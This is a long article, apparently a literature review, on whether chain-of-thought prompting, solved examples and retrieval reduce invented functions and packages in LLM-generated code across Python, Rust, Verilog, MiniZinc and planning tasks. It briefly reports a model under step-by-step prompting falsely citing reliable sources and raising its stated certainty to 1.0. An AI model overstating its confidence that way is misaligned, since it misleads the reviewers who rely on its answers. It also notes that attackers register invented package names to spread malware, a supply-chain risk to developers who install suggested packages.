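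In an example from Liu and colleagues, explaining the task first improved the model's program but did not make it correct. The task is to add up the absolute values in a list and multiply the total by the product of the signs, where the sign of a number is 1, −1 or 0. The first program instead took the absolute value of the product of the numbers. After explaining the task, the model wrote a program with the right structure, but it treated every sign as 1 or −1. This program correctly gives −5 for [2, −3], but for [2, −3, 0] it gives 5 or −5 instead of 0.

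These results provide little evidence about invented libraries, because HumanEval tasks need only Python's built-in functions and standard library. With the plain prompt, the sample contained 33 hallucinations, including 28 that conflicted with the request and 3 that conflicted with real-world knowledge. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced these counts to 15 and 0. The drop from 28 to 15 suggests that reasoning kept the model closer to the request, but three knowledge errors are too few to support any conclusion about that category.

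CoderEval was a harder test for retrieval because its functions depend on other code in the same project. Knowledge hallucinations fell from 21 to 9 and conflicts with the request from 38 to 17, so retrieval did more than fill in missing names. In one task, the model had used `self.my_dict`, an attribute the class did not have, instead of `self.__order`. The search found a method with much the same logic in another class of the project, and the model followed it. The retrieved method served as a worked example, so part of this gain could fairly be credited to few-shot prompting.

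In a separate check, Liu and colleagues took nine of the model's programs whose hallucinations they had traced to missing domain knowledge. Seven misused a library or the project's own code. When they added retrieved code to the prompt, only two still did.

The experiment doesn't show which method works better, because chain-of-thought was tested only on HumanEval and retrieval only on CoderEval. Retrieval had plenty to add on CoderEval because the prompt left out the surrounding code, but it would have had almost nothing to add on HumanEval. The samples are also small. If they are treated as independent, the fall from 30 hallucinating programs to 18 is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05), while the fall from 62 to 29 is clearly significant. Chain-of-thought still needs to be tested on CoderEval, ideally with a model large enough to benefit from reasoning.

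Liu and colleagues did not test worked examples as a separate method, but they did measure how hallucinations varied with the length of the task description. Hallucinations became rarer as descriptions grew to about 350 tokens, then became clearly more common. Longer descriptions were also more complicated, and complexity explained most of the effect, so simple examples may do no harm even if they make the prompt long.

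### What a reasoning model still invents

The labelled programs came from five models, and the one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, hallucinated least. Among the other four, the most common type of hallucination was behaviour that conflicted with the request, which ranked third for DeepSeek-R1. But errors in library and project knowledge made up a larger share of DeepSeek-R1's hallucinations than of any other model's.

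DeepSeek-R1 made few errors in total, so the large share that were invented names does not mean it invented more names than the other models. The result does fit the view that training a model to reason removes the errors that reasoning can catch and leaves those that depend on knowing a fact. But DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, while the three other open models have between 1.3 and 7 billion, so its size may have helped as much as its reasoning. Most of the library and project errors came from CoderEval tasks, where the prompt withheld the code that the function had to call, so the model could not have worked out the name of an attribute in an unseen file by reasoning.

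### Invented packages in Python and JavaScript

Researchers have measured invented packages far more thoroughly than invented functions, partly because attackers can exploit invented packages. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) provided the baseline in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

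Spracklen and colleagues also tried to reduce the rate of invented libraries, and name four approaches: retrieval, feedback from the model checking its own answer, changes to how the model selects words, and further training. They report significant reductions without loss of code quality. None of the four is chain-of-thought or few-shot prompting.

Newer models invent packages less often than the 2024 averages, but even the best of them does no better than the best model of that year. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live package registries in November:

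| Model | Share of named packages that were invented | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The lowest rate in the 2024 tests was 3.59%, for GPT-4 Turbo. The rate for the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, is now within the range of the commercial models' rates. GPT-5.4-mini has the worst figure in the first column and the best in the second because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code contains no packages. The newer models' true rates may be somewhat higher, since Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts in January 2025 and these models may have trained on them.

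Small choices in how the code was checked affected the reported rates nearly as much as the choice of model. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, about a quarter higher. They used lists from 2025 and counted some correct import statements as inventions. Python programmers write `import cv2` to use a package installed as `opencv-python`, so a checker that looks for a package named `cv2` can flag a working program. Accounting for these name differences removed more false inventions than any other correction for most of the models.

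In Churilov's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer packages than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Earlier versions of the paper partly credited extended thinking, the setting that makes Claude models reason before answering. Churilov has since withdrawn that explanation because his program had not switched the setting on for either model. He also ran GPT-5.4-mini at minimal reasoning effort to save money. The study therefore shows how often these models invent packages with little or no added reasoning, but it did not test whether more reasoning would change the rate.

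All five models invented 104 of the same package names. Churilov suggests that the models may share sources, such as tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name, and may stretch naming conventions in the same way. Reasoning is poorly suited to correcting these shared errors, because it starts from a firm but false memory. Attackers have so far exploited few of the names. Of 2,282 names that matched no real package when a model wrote them, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one of those carried malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries had already removed.

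### Rust crates

Python and JavaScript have the most public code, so they are a mild test. Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software, is closer to specialised code. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) cites a public code collection with about 40 gigabytes of Rust, against roughly 190 of Python and 480 of JavaScript. The study used 2,794 tasks built from Stack Overflow questions, documented functions on GitHub and descriptions of popular crates (Rust packages). It tested 14 models, counting several sizes of the same model separately. In the main comparison, six models named 48,494 crates, of which 10,779 (22.23%) were not on the list of real crates. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 16.18%, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90%.

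That is several times the rate for Python, but the two rates measure different things. Of the invented crates, 45.47% were real parts of Rust's standard library that the program had referred to wrongly. For example, a Rust programmer who wants to start a thread writes `use std::thread;` and then `thread::spawn(...)`. Without the first line, the program fails to compile because `thread` is undefined. Zheng and colleagues count this as an invented crate, although the model hasn't made up a library. `thread` was the most frequent invented crate, with 1,086 appearances.

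Some of the other entries look like counting errors. Half of the ten most frequent names are ordinary Rust types with a stray "t" in front, such as `trefcell`, `thashset` and `tu32`. No obvious pattern in Rust would lead a model to write these. More likely, the program that extracted the names read a tab character, often written `\t`, as the letter "t". If so, the 22.23% is too high, but we can't tell from the paper by how much.

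A reasoning step might also prevent errors like the missing `use` line. The model has already learned what `thread` does. It only has to connect the name with the standard library and the import it needs, much as the model in the register example had to connect "asynchronous" with the sensitivity list. Zheng and colleagues did not test a chain-of-thought prompt, but one of the two methods they tried is similar.

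That method is self-refinement. The prompt tells the model to recognise anything in the standard library and write its full path, and to check the exact name of every outside crate. If the model decides that a name is invented, it writes the program again without it, up to three times. The other method is retrieval. A search picks the five crates that best fit the task from the 10,000 most downloaded, and the prompt adds their names and descriptions. It also lists ten standard-library names that models often misuse, with an order to use the standard library for them. The researchers ran both on three open models:

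| Prompt | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | OpenCoder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.92% | 19.28% | 20.07% |
| Retrieval | 20.0% | 18.32% | 20.41% |
| Self-refinement | 18.66% | 17.06% | 17.76% |

Zheng and colleagues describe both retrieval and self-refinement as ineffective, which is slightly too harsh on self-refinement. It lowered the rate for all three models, by 2.2 to 3.3 points, whereas retrieval lowered it for two and raised it for the third. A written check by the model therefore did better than retrieval here, the opposite of what the argument from missing facts predicts. However, the gain is small, and it may have come from a rule about the standard library in the same prompt rather than from the checking.

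### Defences on small models in four languages

Djire and colleagues got far better results from retrieval, in Rust as well. They tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Their seven defences were retrieval, self-refinement and five ways of changing how the model picks each word, the simplest of which is greedy decoding. These are the average rates of invented packages for the eight models, calculated from the study's results for each model:

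| Language | Ordinary sampling | Greedy decoding | Self-refinement | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 19.4% | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 36.1% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 30.3% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 34.7% | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| All | 29.7% | 25.6% | 25.6% | 18.1% |

According to the abstract, retrieval reduced the rate in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. In the detailed results, it beat ordinary sampling in 24 combinations and had the lowest rate of any method in 19. In JavaScript, however, it raised the rate for seven of the eight models. The researchers suspect their search index for npm, the JavaScript registry, or its settings, and advise checking both before deploying such a system.

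Retrieval probably did so much better on Rust than in the crate study because the task was easier for a search. Djire and colleagues asked only for a list of packages. They based each request on the description of one of a language's 1,000 most popular packages, so searching package descriptions would usually put a suitable one near the top. Zheng and colleagues asked for whole programs, and a list of five relevant crates does not stop a model from writing `thread` without importing it.

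Self-refinement did no better on average than greedy decoding, which needs no extra prompt. For Python, self-refinement also halved the number of packages that the models recommended, from 79,965 to 39,465. In a further test, where the models wrote complete programs, it increased the number of both real and invented packages. Djire and colleagues left retrieval out of this test, so their study doesn't show whether retrieval's large gains on lists would carry over to code.

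### Prompts that name a fabricated package

Djire and colleagues also tried telling models to install and use a package that does not exist. They took 1,000 invented names each from Python and JavaScript, and reused them for Ruby and Rust. Hallucination rates rose for every model, by an average of 21 to 58 percentage points across the four languages. Mistral-7B, the most reliable model with ordinary requests, rose from 8–25% to 47–77%. Over all 32 combinations of model and language, the rate averaged 73.2% with no defence, 59.9% with self-refinement and 59.3% with retrieval.

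A model told to use a named package is partly just following the instruction, so these numbers exaggerate the risk in normal work, although engineers do misremember names and ask for them. The result also matters for few-shot prompting, because worked examples put names in the prompt too. Djire and colleagues attribute the rise to the fabricated name becoming a strong anchor for what the model writes next. A correct name in an example should have the same effect, which would explain why examples helped so much with vehicle signals. An outdated name would too, which is presumably how old function names got into the PennyLane programs that Shao and colleagues generated from retrieved examples.

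### Which studies tested the prompts

Most of the evidence on invented packages does not concern the two prompting methods at all:

| Study | Chain-of-thought | Worked examples | Retrieval | Self-checking or restating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes, on HumanEval only | Not as a separate method | Yes, on CoderEval only | Yes, on HumanEval only |
| Spracklen and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
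| Churilov | No | No | No | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Djire and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these studies measured whether "think step by step" or a few solved examples would lower the rate of invented packages, so they aren't evidence for or against either kind of prompt. Self-refinement is the closest substitute for a reasoning prompt in this group, and its gains were small on ordinary requests.

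The best evidence on invented functions and settings, rather than whole packages, is still Jouini's work on Terraform. Far fewer files broke the provider's schema with one solved example in the prompt than with a chain-of-thought prompt. This favours examples over reasoning steps for this kind of error, although an optimiser chose the example.

### Whether written reasoning helps a reviewer

Even when reasoning steps don't prevent an invention, they might still help a reviewer notice it. A reviewer who reads "the `execute` function prepares and submits the job in one call" can look up that specific claim. Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained an invented fact, so a false claim in the steps is a warning sign.

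A counterargument is that fluent reasoning makes a wrong answer look better supported. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested this with automatic detectors, which try to flag hallucinations from a model's output or internal state. They measured each detector by the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 50% is no better than guessing. One simple detector uses the probability that the model assigns to its answer. On MMLU exam questions, chain-of-thought raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 80.79% to 91.57%, while this detector's score fell from 79.97% to 76.07%. The model had become more confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

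Cheng and colleagues then compared eight detectors on three sets of factual questions and one of news summaries, using four models, three kinds of chain-of-thought prompt and two ways of deciding which answers were wrong. Detection got worse with chain-of-thought in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. If the prompts had made no difference, about half would have got worse by chance, so this suggests a real but modest effect. Part of the effect may come from selection. If chain-of-thought corrects the mistakes that are easiest to spot, the remaining ones will be harder to detect even if the reasoning hides nothing.

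Step-by-step prompting did the most harm to detectors that ask the model how sure it is. One model gave the wrong answer when asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With a step-by-step prompt, it added that the answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. A model that calls an invented package well established and widely used would mislead a reviewer in the same way, particularly a reviewer who doesn't know the field.

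The study covers neither code nor human readers, so it can only suggest what a code reviewer would experience. The detectors that held up best ask the model the same question many times and look for disagreement. This would often miss invented packages, because the same names recur when a model repeats a task, and 104 of them recur across five models from four companies. A reviewer can avoid that problem by looking the name up in the registry or in the installed version of the library, which the detectors could not do. But attackers register invented names too, so a reviewer who finds an unfamiliar package also needs to check who published it and when.

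## Whether gains carry over to other languages and models

Most results so far come from one language and a handful of models. Reasoning steps helped a small model write Qiskit programs, and solved examples helped with vehicle software, but an engineer designing circuits with a different model can't assume that either will help. The Verilog study by Collini and colleagues is the best test of this because they gave the same prompts to 18 models and checked the circuits in two ways.

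### The same Verilog prompts on 18 models

Seven of the models are commercial ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other eleven are open models with 3 to 16 billion parameters, and four of those had further training on Verilog. One benchmark, VerilogEval, has 156 tasks from a teaching website and tests each circuit in a simulator. The other, VeriThoughts, uses a formal equivalence check. For every task, each model wrote 20 programs with each of these prompts:

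1. The benchmark's plain prompt.
2. A fixed format, in which the model must return its answer in labelled fields.
3. The fixed format with an extra field for reasoning, which comes before the code.
4. Rewriting, in which the model first clarifies the specification and then writes code from its own version.
5. Rewriting with reasoning steps.

Collini and colleagues tested all five prompts with and without three solved examples, giving ten conditions. They call the second prompt "structured", which refers to the layout of the answer, not to structured chain-of-thought. None of the conditions adds reasoning to the plain prompt, so they tested the effect of reasoning only in combination with a format or a rewriting step.

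The table gives the change in pass@10 from the plain prompt, in percentage points and without solved examples:

| Model | VeriThoughts, format | VeriThoughts, format and reasoning | VerilogEval, format | VerilogEval, format and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.9 | +2.7 | −1.6 | +5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +2.3 | +6.5 | −1.5 | +7.1 |
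| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 16B | −34.0 | +3.8 | −16.9 | +3.7 |
| VeriReason-3B, fine-tuned | +11.8 | +14.9 | +4.3 | +8.6 |
| VeriThoughts-7B, fine-tuned | −16.6 | −27.8 | −21.4 | −20.6 |
| VeriThoughts-14B, fine-tuned | −28.5 | −34.7 | −31.5 | −27.1 |

With the format and reasoning together, 14 of the 18 models improved on both benchmarks, so the direction of the effect carried over fairly well. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the two VeriThoughts models, whose developers also built the VeriThoughts benchmark. The two GPT-5 models already reason before answering, and their scores hardly changed. GPT-5 mini had little to gain on VeriThoughts, where it reached 97.2% with the plain prompt.

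For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the measured gain from chain-of-thought depends heavily on the baseline. On VeriThoughts, the fixed format cut the model's pass@10 from 86.0% with the plain prompt to 52.0%, and adding reasoning raised it to 89.9%. That is a gain of about 38 points over the fixed format alone, but less than four over the plain prompt.

The gains also shrink at pass@1. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 6.5 and 7.1 points at pass@10, but only 1.0 and 2.3 points at pass@1. On VerilogEval, 9 of the 11 open models improved at pass@10 with the format and reasoning, and only 3 improved at pass@1. The three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder show how this happens. These are their VerilogEval scores with the fixed format, before and after adding reasoning:

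| Model | Pass@1, format | Pass@1, with reasoning | Pass@10, format | Pass@10, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 18.0% | 16.5% | 37.1% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.4% | 33.7% | 46.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.6% | 37.8% | 53.1% | 60.1% |

Reasoning made any single program less likely to be correct but made it more likely that at least one of ten was. All three models showed this pattern on VeriThoughts, where the smallest model's pass@1 fell from 66.1% to 43.9%. Reasoning probably made the answers more varied, which helps only if tests can identify the correct ones.

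### Why the fine-tuned models got worse

With the plain prompt, VeriThoughts-7B had the best pass@1 of any open model on its own benchmark, at 76.4%. With the format and reasoning, its score fell to 23.8%. Collini and colleagues say the model learned one rigid layout through reinforcement learning and lost some of its ability to follow other instructions.

Their own description of the models doesn't support the first half of that explanation, because it lists the VeriThoughts models as trained only by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The VeriReason models were the ones trained with reinforcement learning, and they improved with the same format. Supervised training could produce the same rigidity, so the second half may still be right. The VeriThoughts training data also included reasoning traces, so those models already have their own way of reasoning,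 and the new prompt requires a different one.

Collini and colleagues did not sort the failures by type, so some of the failed programs may have contained correct Verilog in the wrong place. They found a fault of this kind in GPT-5 mini, whose pass@1 on VeriThoughts fell from 92.5% to 51.4% with the rewriting prompt. The model was adding a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a circuit and checks the outputs, and this extra code made the evaluation fail. Once the researchers removed the testbenches, its results were in line with the others. The published scores seem to include the fault, so the drop is not evidence that the model became worse at Verilog.

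### Solved examples in Verilog

Adding the three solved examples, which show common Verilog idioms, to the plain prompt had these effects on pass@1:

| Model | VeriThoughts, no examples | VeriThoughts, three examples | VerilogEval, no examples | VerilogEval, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9% | 7.0% | 20.8% | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 16.0% | 20.7% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.9% | 69.1% | 49.4% | 51.0% |
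| VeriReason-3B | 53.4% | 61.2% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| VeriReason-7B | 59.1% | 28.7% | 34.4% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 93.1% | 67.2% | 73.6% |

Size alone doesn't explain this pattern, because the smaller VeriReason model gained and the larger one lost. For the small Qwen models, the loss from adding examples depended on the rest of the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25 points on VeriThoughts when examples were added to the plain prompt, but less than one point when the prompt also specified the format. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 87.0% to 95.6% with examples, and to 95.5% with either the specified format alone or both changes. Since the gains didn't add up, both changes probably just showed the model what kind of answer the benchmark required.

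An earlier study looked at what models take from an example. Pinckney, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting VerilogEval*, gave 14 models one solved example, a circuit that adds one to its input and has no clock. They posed the same 156 problems in two layouts. In the completion layout, the model continues a module whose first lines are already there. In the specification layout, it gets a question that lists the inputs and outputs and writes the whole module. Some of the pass@1 scores were:

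| Model | Completion, no example | Completion, one example | Specification, no example | Specification, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.6% | 50.1% | 31.7% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 59.5% | 61.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.1% | 60.7% | 61.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.3% | 33.0% | 39.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.1% | 36.5% | 43.9% | 40.5% |

The example raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10 points in one layout and lowered it by 4 in the other. The effects were reversed for Llama 3.1 70B. So a gain from an example may not hold when the layout changes, even if the model, language and problems stay the same.

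Pinckney and colleagues examined 20 attempts by Llama 3 70B at each of two problems. The first asks for a circuit that counts the ones in a 3-bit input, which needs no clock. The second asks for eight flip-flops, which each store one bit at every clock tick.

| Examples in the prompt | Counting, completion | Flip-flops, completion | Counting, specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
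| 1 | 65% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Without an example, the model tried to use a clock that the counting circuit didn't have. Adding an example without a clock corrected this in most attempts. The model had always got the flip-flops right without examples, but with them it usually left out `endmodule`, the keyword that closes a Verilog module, even though every example contained it. A correct example therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will copy the right part of it.

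The drop from 75% to 0% in the last column has a simpler cause. The example named its input `in_`, and the model used that name in place of the one in the task:

```verilog
input  [2:0] in     // the name the task required
input  [2:0] in_    // the name copied from the example
```

The counting logic may have been correct, but the test could not connect to the circuit. The same copying made solved examples useful for vehicle signals, where the copied names were correct. Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, solved both problems every time with any number of examples. All of these models are now old, and Collini and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash passes 90.7% of VerilogEval on the first try with the plain prompt, so a current commercial model is unlikely to fail either problem. A small model that a company runs on its own machines could still fail them.

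Choosing new examples for each task can avoid a bad match. In *DeepV*, Ibnat, Calzada and colleagues (2025) search a collection of 20,392 compilable Verilog modules for designs similar to the request. They report that this improved GPT-5's performance on VerilogEval by nearly 17% without further training. The collection comes partly from GitHub, where solutions to the teaching website's exercises are probably easy to find, so some of the gain may come from retrieving near-copies of the answers.

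### The claimed ceiling

Collini and colleagues conclude that prompting runs into a "capacity ceiling" in Verilog because even a clear prompt can't give a model hardware knowledge it lacks. They consider further training on Verilog essential for production work.

The paper's main evidence is an experiment with automatic prompt optimisation. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, read the failures on 100 practice problems and repeatedly rewrote the instructions for two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4.1 nano. The new prompts scored about the same as the format with reasoning. A longer search produced more detailed prompts but no better scores. The prompt for Qwen2.5-14B included correct rules about resets and signal types, so a lack of good advice doesn't explain the result.

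Two models are weak evidence for a general ceiling, and a similar method helped in Jouini's Terraform tests, partly by stating which block a setting belongs in. A rule like that supplies a missing fact, but Verilog tasks may depend more on reasoning about timing, which a rule can't supply. If so, the ceiling holds for some languages but is much higher for others. The DeepV result also suggests that text added to a prompt can still help with Verilog if it contains relevant designs instead of general advice.

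The claim that further training is indispensable fits poorly with the study's results. None of the four fine-tuned models exceeded 45% at pass@1 on VerilogEval under any condition, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.7% with the plain prompt. Even Qwen2.5-14B, which had no special Verilog training, scored 49.4% with the plain prompt. The fine-tuned models have at most 14 billion parameters, so the comparison is largely one of size. The claim holds up better for a company that must keep its designs off outside servers and can run only small models. On VeriThoughts, no prompt brought a general model of up to 16 billion parameters above the 76.4% that VeriThoughts-7B reached with the plain prompt, though the closest, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, came within a point.

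### Constraint models in MiniZinc

MiniZinc is a language for problems such as timetabling and production planning. The programmer states the unknowns and the rules they must obey, and a separate program, the solver, searches for an answer. It is far scarcer in public code than Python. Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda (2026), in *Text2Model*, had GPT-5.2 translate 1,318 problems from English into MiniZinc and counted how many of the results ran and how many gave the right answer:

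| Prompt | Ran | Right answer | Right answers among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1,094 | 848 | 77.5% |
| Chain-of-thought | 1,163 | 913 | 78.5% |
| Chain-of-thought, then a correction using the grammar | 1,271 | 956 | 75.2% |

The second prompt solved 65 more problems, which looks like a clear success for reasoning steps in a new language. But it contains very little chain-of-thought. It forbids any output except MiniZinc code, so the model can't write out its reasoning, although GPT-5.2 may reason before it answers. What the prompt adds is a template with four headings, samples of the input data and 15 rules for writing MiniZinc. One rule says how to loop over a range when M is a number:

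```minizinc
constraint forall(i in M)(x[i] <= cap[i]);     % type error
constraint forall(i in 1..M)(x[i] <= cap[i]);  % correct
```

This is a fact about the language, and the results look like the effect of supplying facts, since more programs ran but the share of running programs that were correct barely changed. Nekrasov and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added documentation to Terraform prompts. It also appears in the third row, where returning the error message together with MiniZinc's formal grammar led to 108 more programs running but only 43 more being correct.

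The gain also depended on the model. Kadıoğlu and colleagues had earlier tried both prompts with GPT-4 on the 110 problems they had checked by hand. Their percentages work out to 19 problems solved zero-shot and 31 with the longer prompt. On what appear to be the same 110 problems, GPT-5.2 solved 41 zero-shot and 42 with the longer prompt. The rules evidently added little to what the newer model had already learned, at least for these problems. Nearly all of its overall gain came from the other 1,208.

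A fine-tuned model did worst, as in Verilog. OptiMind is a 20-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained to write Python for the commercial solver Gurobi. It solved one of the 110 MiniZinc problems with the zero-shot prompt and four with the longer prompt. This test is harsher than the Verilog one because the model had to write in a different language from the one it had specialised in. Kadıoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that OptiMind may need prompts designed around Gurobi.

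### Larger problems than the examples show

A real task may be much larger than the solved examples in a prompt. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a program must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and only when nothing is on top of it. Adding blocks makes the puzzle harder, and a simple program can check every answer.

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that chain-of-thought prompts helped only when their examples closely matched the kind of problem, and that the benefit faded as the stacks of blocks grew taller than those in the examples. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reported that models copied the style of the worked reasoning but often missed the solution. The models apparently learned what a solution looks like, but not a procedure that works for problems of any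 size.

Newer models have overturned most of this. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested seven models on 360 new planning problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Every model got the same prompt, which contained two solved examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. The table gives the number solved, and in the last column the researchers had replaced every meaningful name with a random string:

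| Model or program | Blocksworld (45) | All problems (360) | All problems, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 29 | 234 | 234 |

The prompt was the same for GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, so the difference comes from the models. The prompt also contained no solved problem of the right kind and size for a model to copy. This strongly supports the view that training has done what prompts could not. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) still says that chain-of-thought prompting reliably fails beyond a few blocks, but it relies on sources from 2023 and 2024. Progress is uneven across models, though. On four older sets of planning problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports averages of 97%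 for Gemini 3 Flash and 76.6% for GPT-5 mini with no added method, with large differences between the four sets.

The results with scrambled names are the most relevant to specialised code. The logic of each problem stayed the same, yet GPT-5 solved 53 fewer and GPT-4.1 solved none. A company's private library also has ordinary logic behind names that the model has never seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, so this weakness is shrinking too, although the model often recognised Blocksworld and three other puzzles from their structure alone. It is less likely to recognise a private library that way.

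In industrial control, GPT-5.5 did far worse on the hard PLCWorld cases than on the others. Longer examples might help, but Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

### More examples

In *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025), the effect of adding more examples to a prompt varied by model. The study tested seven models with up to 160 examples on sorting written software requirements into functional ones, which specify what a program must do, and non-functional ones, which cover qualities such as speed or security. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

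For six of the seven models, the best results came from picking examples that shared distinctive words with the requirement, so irrelevant examples don't explain the decline. Tang and colleagues think that the smallest model struggles with long prompts, and that the way Mistral 7B processes long text may explain its steady gains.

Sorting requirements is very different from writing code because the answer is a single label, and a handful of examples can show every label. In a programming task, each further example can introduce a function that the model needs, so the best number of examples is probably higher. Nguyen and colleagues put 22 solved problems in their vehicle prompt, which helped a lot, but they didn't vary the number, so 10 might have worked as well. The finding that the best number differs from model to model does carry over, so an engineer who changes models should repeat the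 comparison.

### Other programming tasks

A technique that works for one programming task may do nothing for another in the same language. Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?*, compared 14 techniques on ten tasks with four models. These are averages over the models for five of the tasks, with the best technique for each:

| Task | Plain prompt | Best technique | What the technique does |
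|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the check in a unit test | 25.24 | 65.44 | Adds the most similar solved examples |
| Translating code | 30.19 | 42.08 | Adds the most similar solved examples |
| Detecting defects | 66.22 | 73.66 | Has the model work through the code in steps |
| Writing code from a description | 23.18 | 24.44 | Has the model choose the most consistent of several answers |
| Fixing bugs | 36.26 | 36.02 | Has the model invent its own examples first |

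The figures for defects are percentages of correct answers. The other figures measure how closely the output resembles a reference answer, so they don't show whether the code works.

Similar examples helped most where the answer has a conventional form. A unit test check is usually one line, such as `assertEquals(5, result)`, and the most similar solved test often contains nearly the same line. Code written from a description varies much more, and the best technique gained about one point there. Working in steps was the best technique for finding defects with three of the four models, and it came first on no other task. The code to check is already in the prompt, so the model has all the facts and only needs to combine them, as in the register example.

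The fourth model, o3-mini, is a reasoning model, and its best technique differed from the others' on most tasks. Giving it a role, such as that of a code reviewer, worked best on three of the ten tasks. Similar examples worked best for all four models on translation and test checks. This fits the translation tests by Wang and colleagues, where one example showed o1-mini a format that it could not have worked out.

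The study is less useful for learning which techniques to avoid. It lists the worst technique for each task twice, and the two lists differ on nine of the ten tasks. For writing code from a description, one list has prompting with similar examples as the worst technique, and the other has a method that explores several lines of reasoning.

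## Whether the prompts keep output consistent

A prompt that suits one language and one model may still produce different code from one run to the next. Defenders of prompting say that a solved example or a written plan keeps the model to one format and one interpretation of the task. Sceptics say that a longer prompt and a longer answer give the output more places to vary. Most of the studies described so far can't settle this because they report averages over many tasks, and an average can stay the same while the individual programs change.

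### Variation between runs

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) should remove this kind of drift, but some variation remains because of rounding. A model scores each candidate token (a word or part of a word) by adding many numbers, and the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If two candidates have almost the same score, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then follows from a different token.

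The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds the numbers differently for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for one batch and still give a different result when the same request lands in another. This explanation comes from the company Thinking Machines Lab, which names varying server load as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers, in a post quoted by Willison (2025). *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to a prompt run alone, in a batch of 32 and in two batches of 128, but in a batch of 8 the answer changed at the 58th token. The demonstration does not measure how often this happens.

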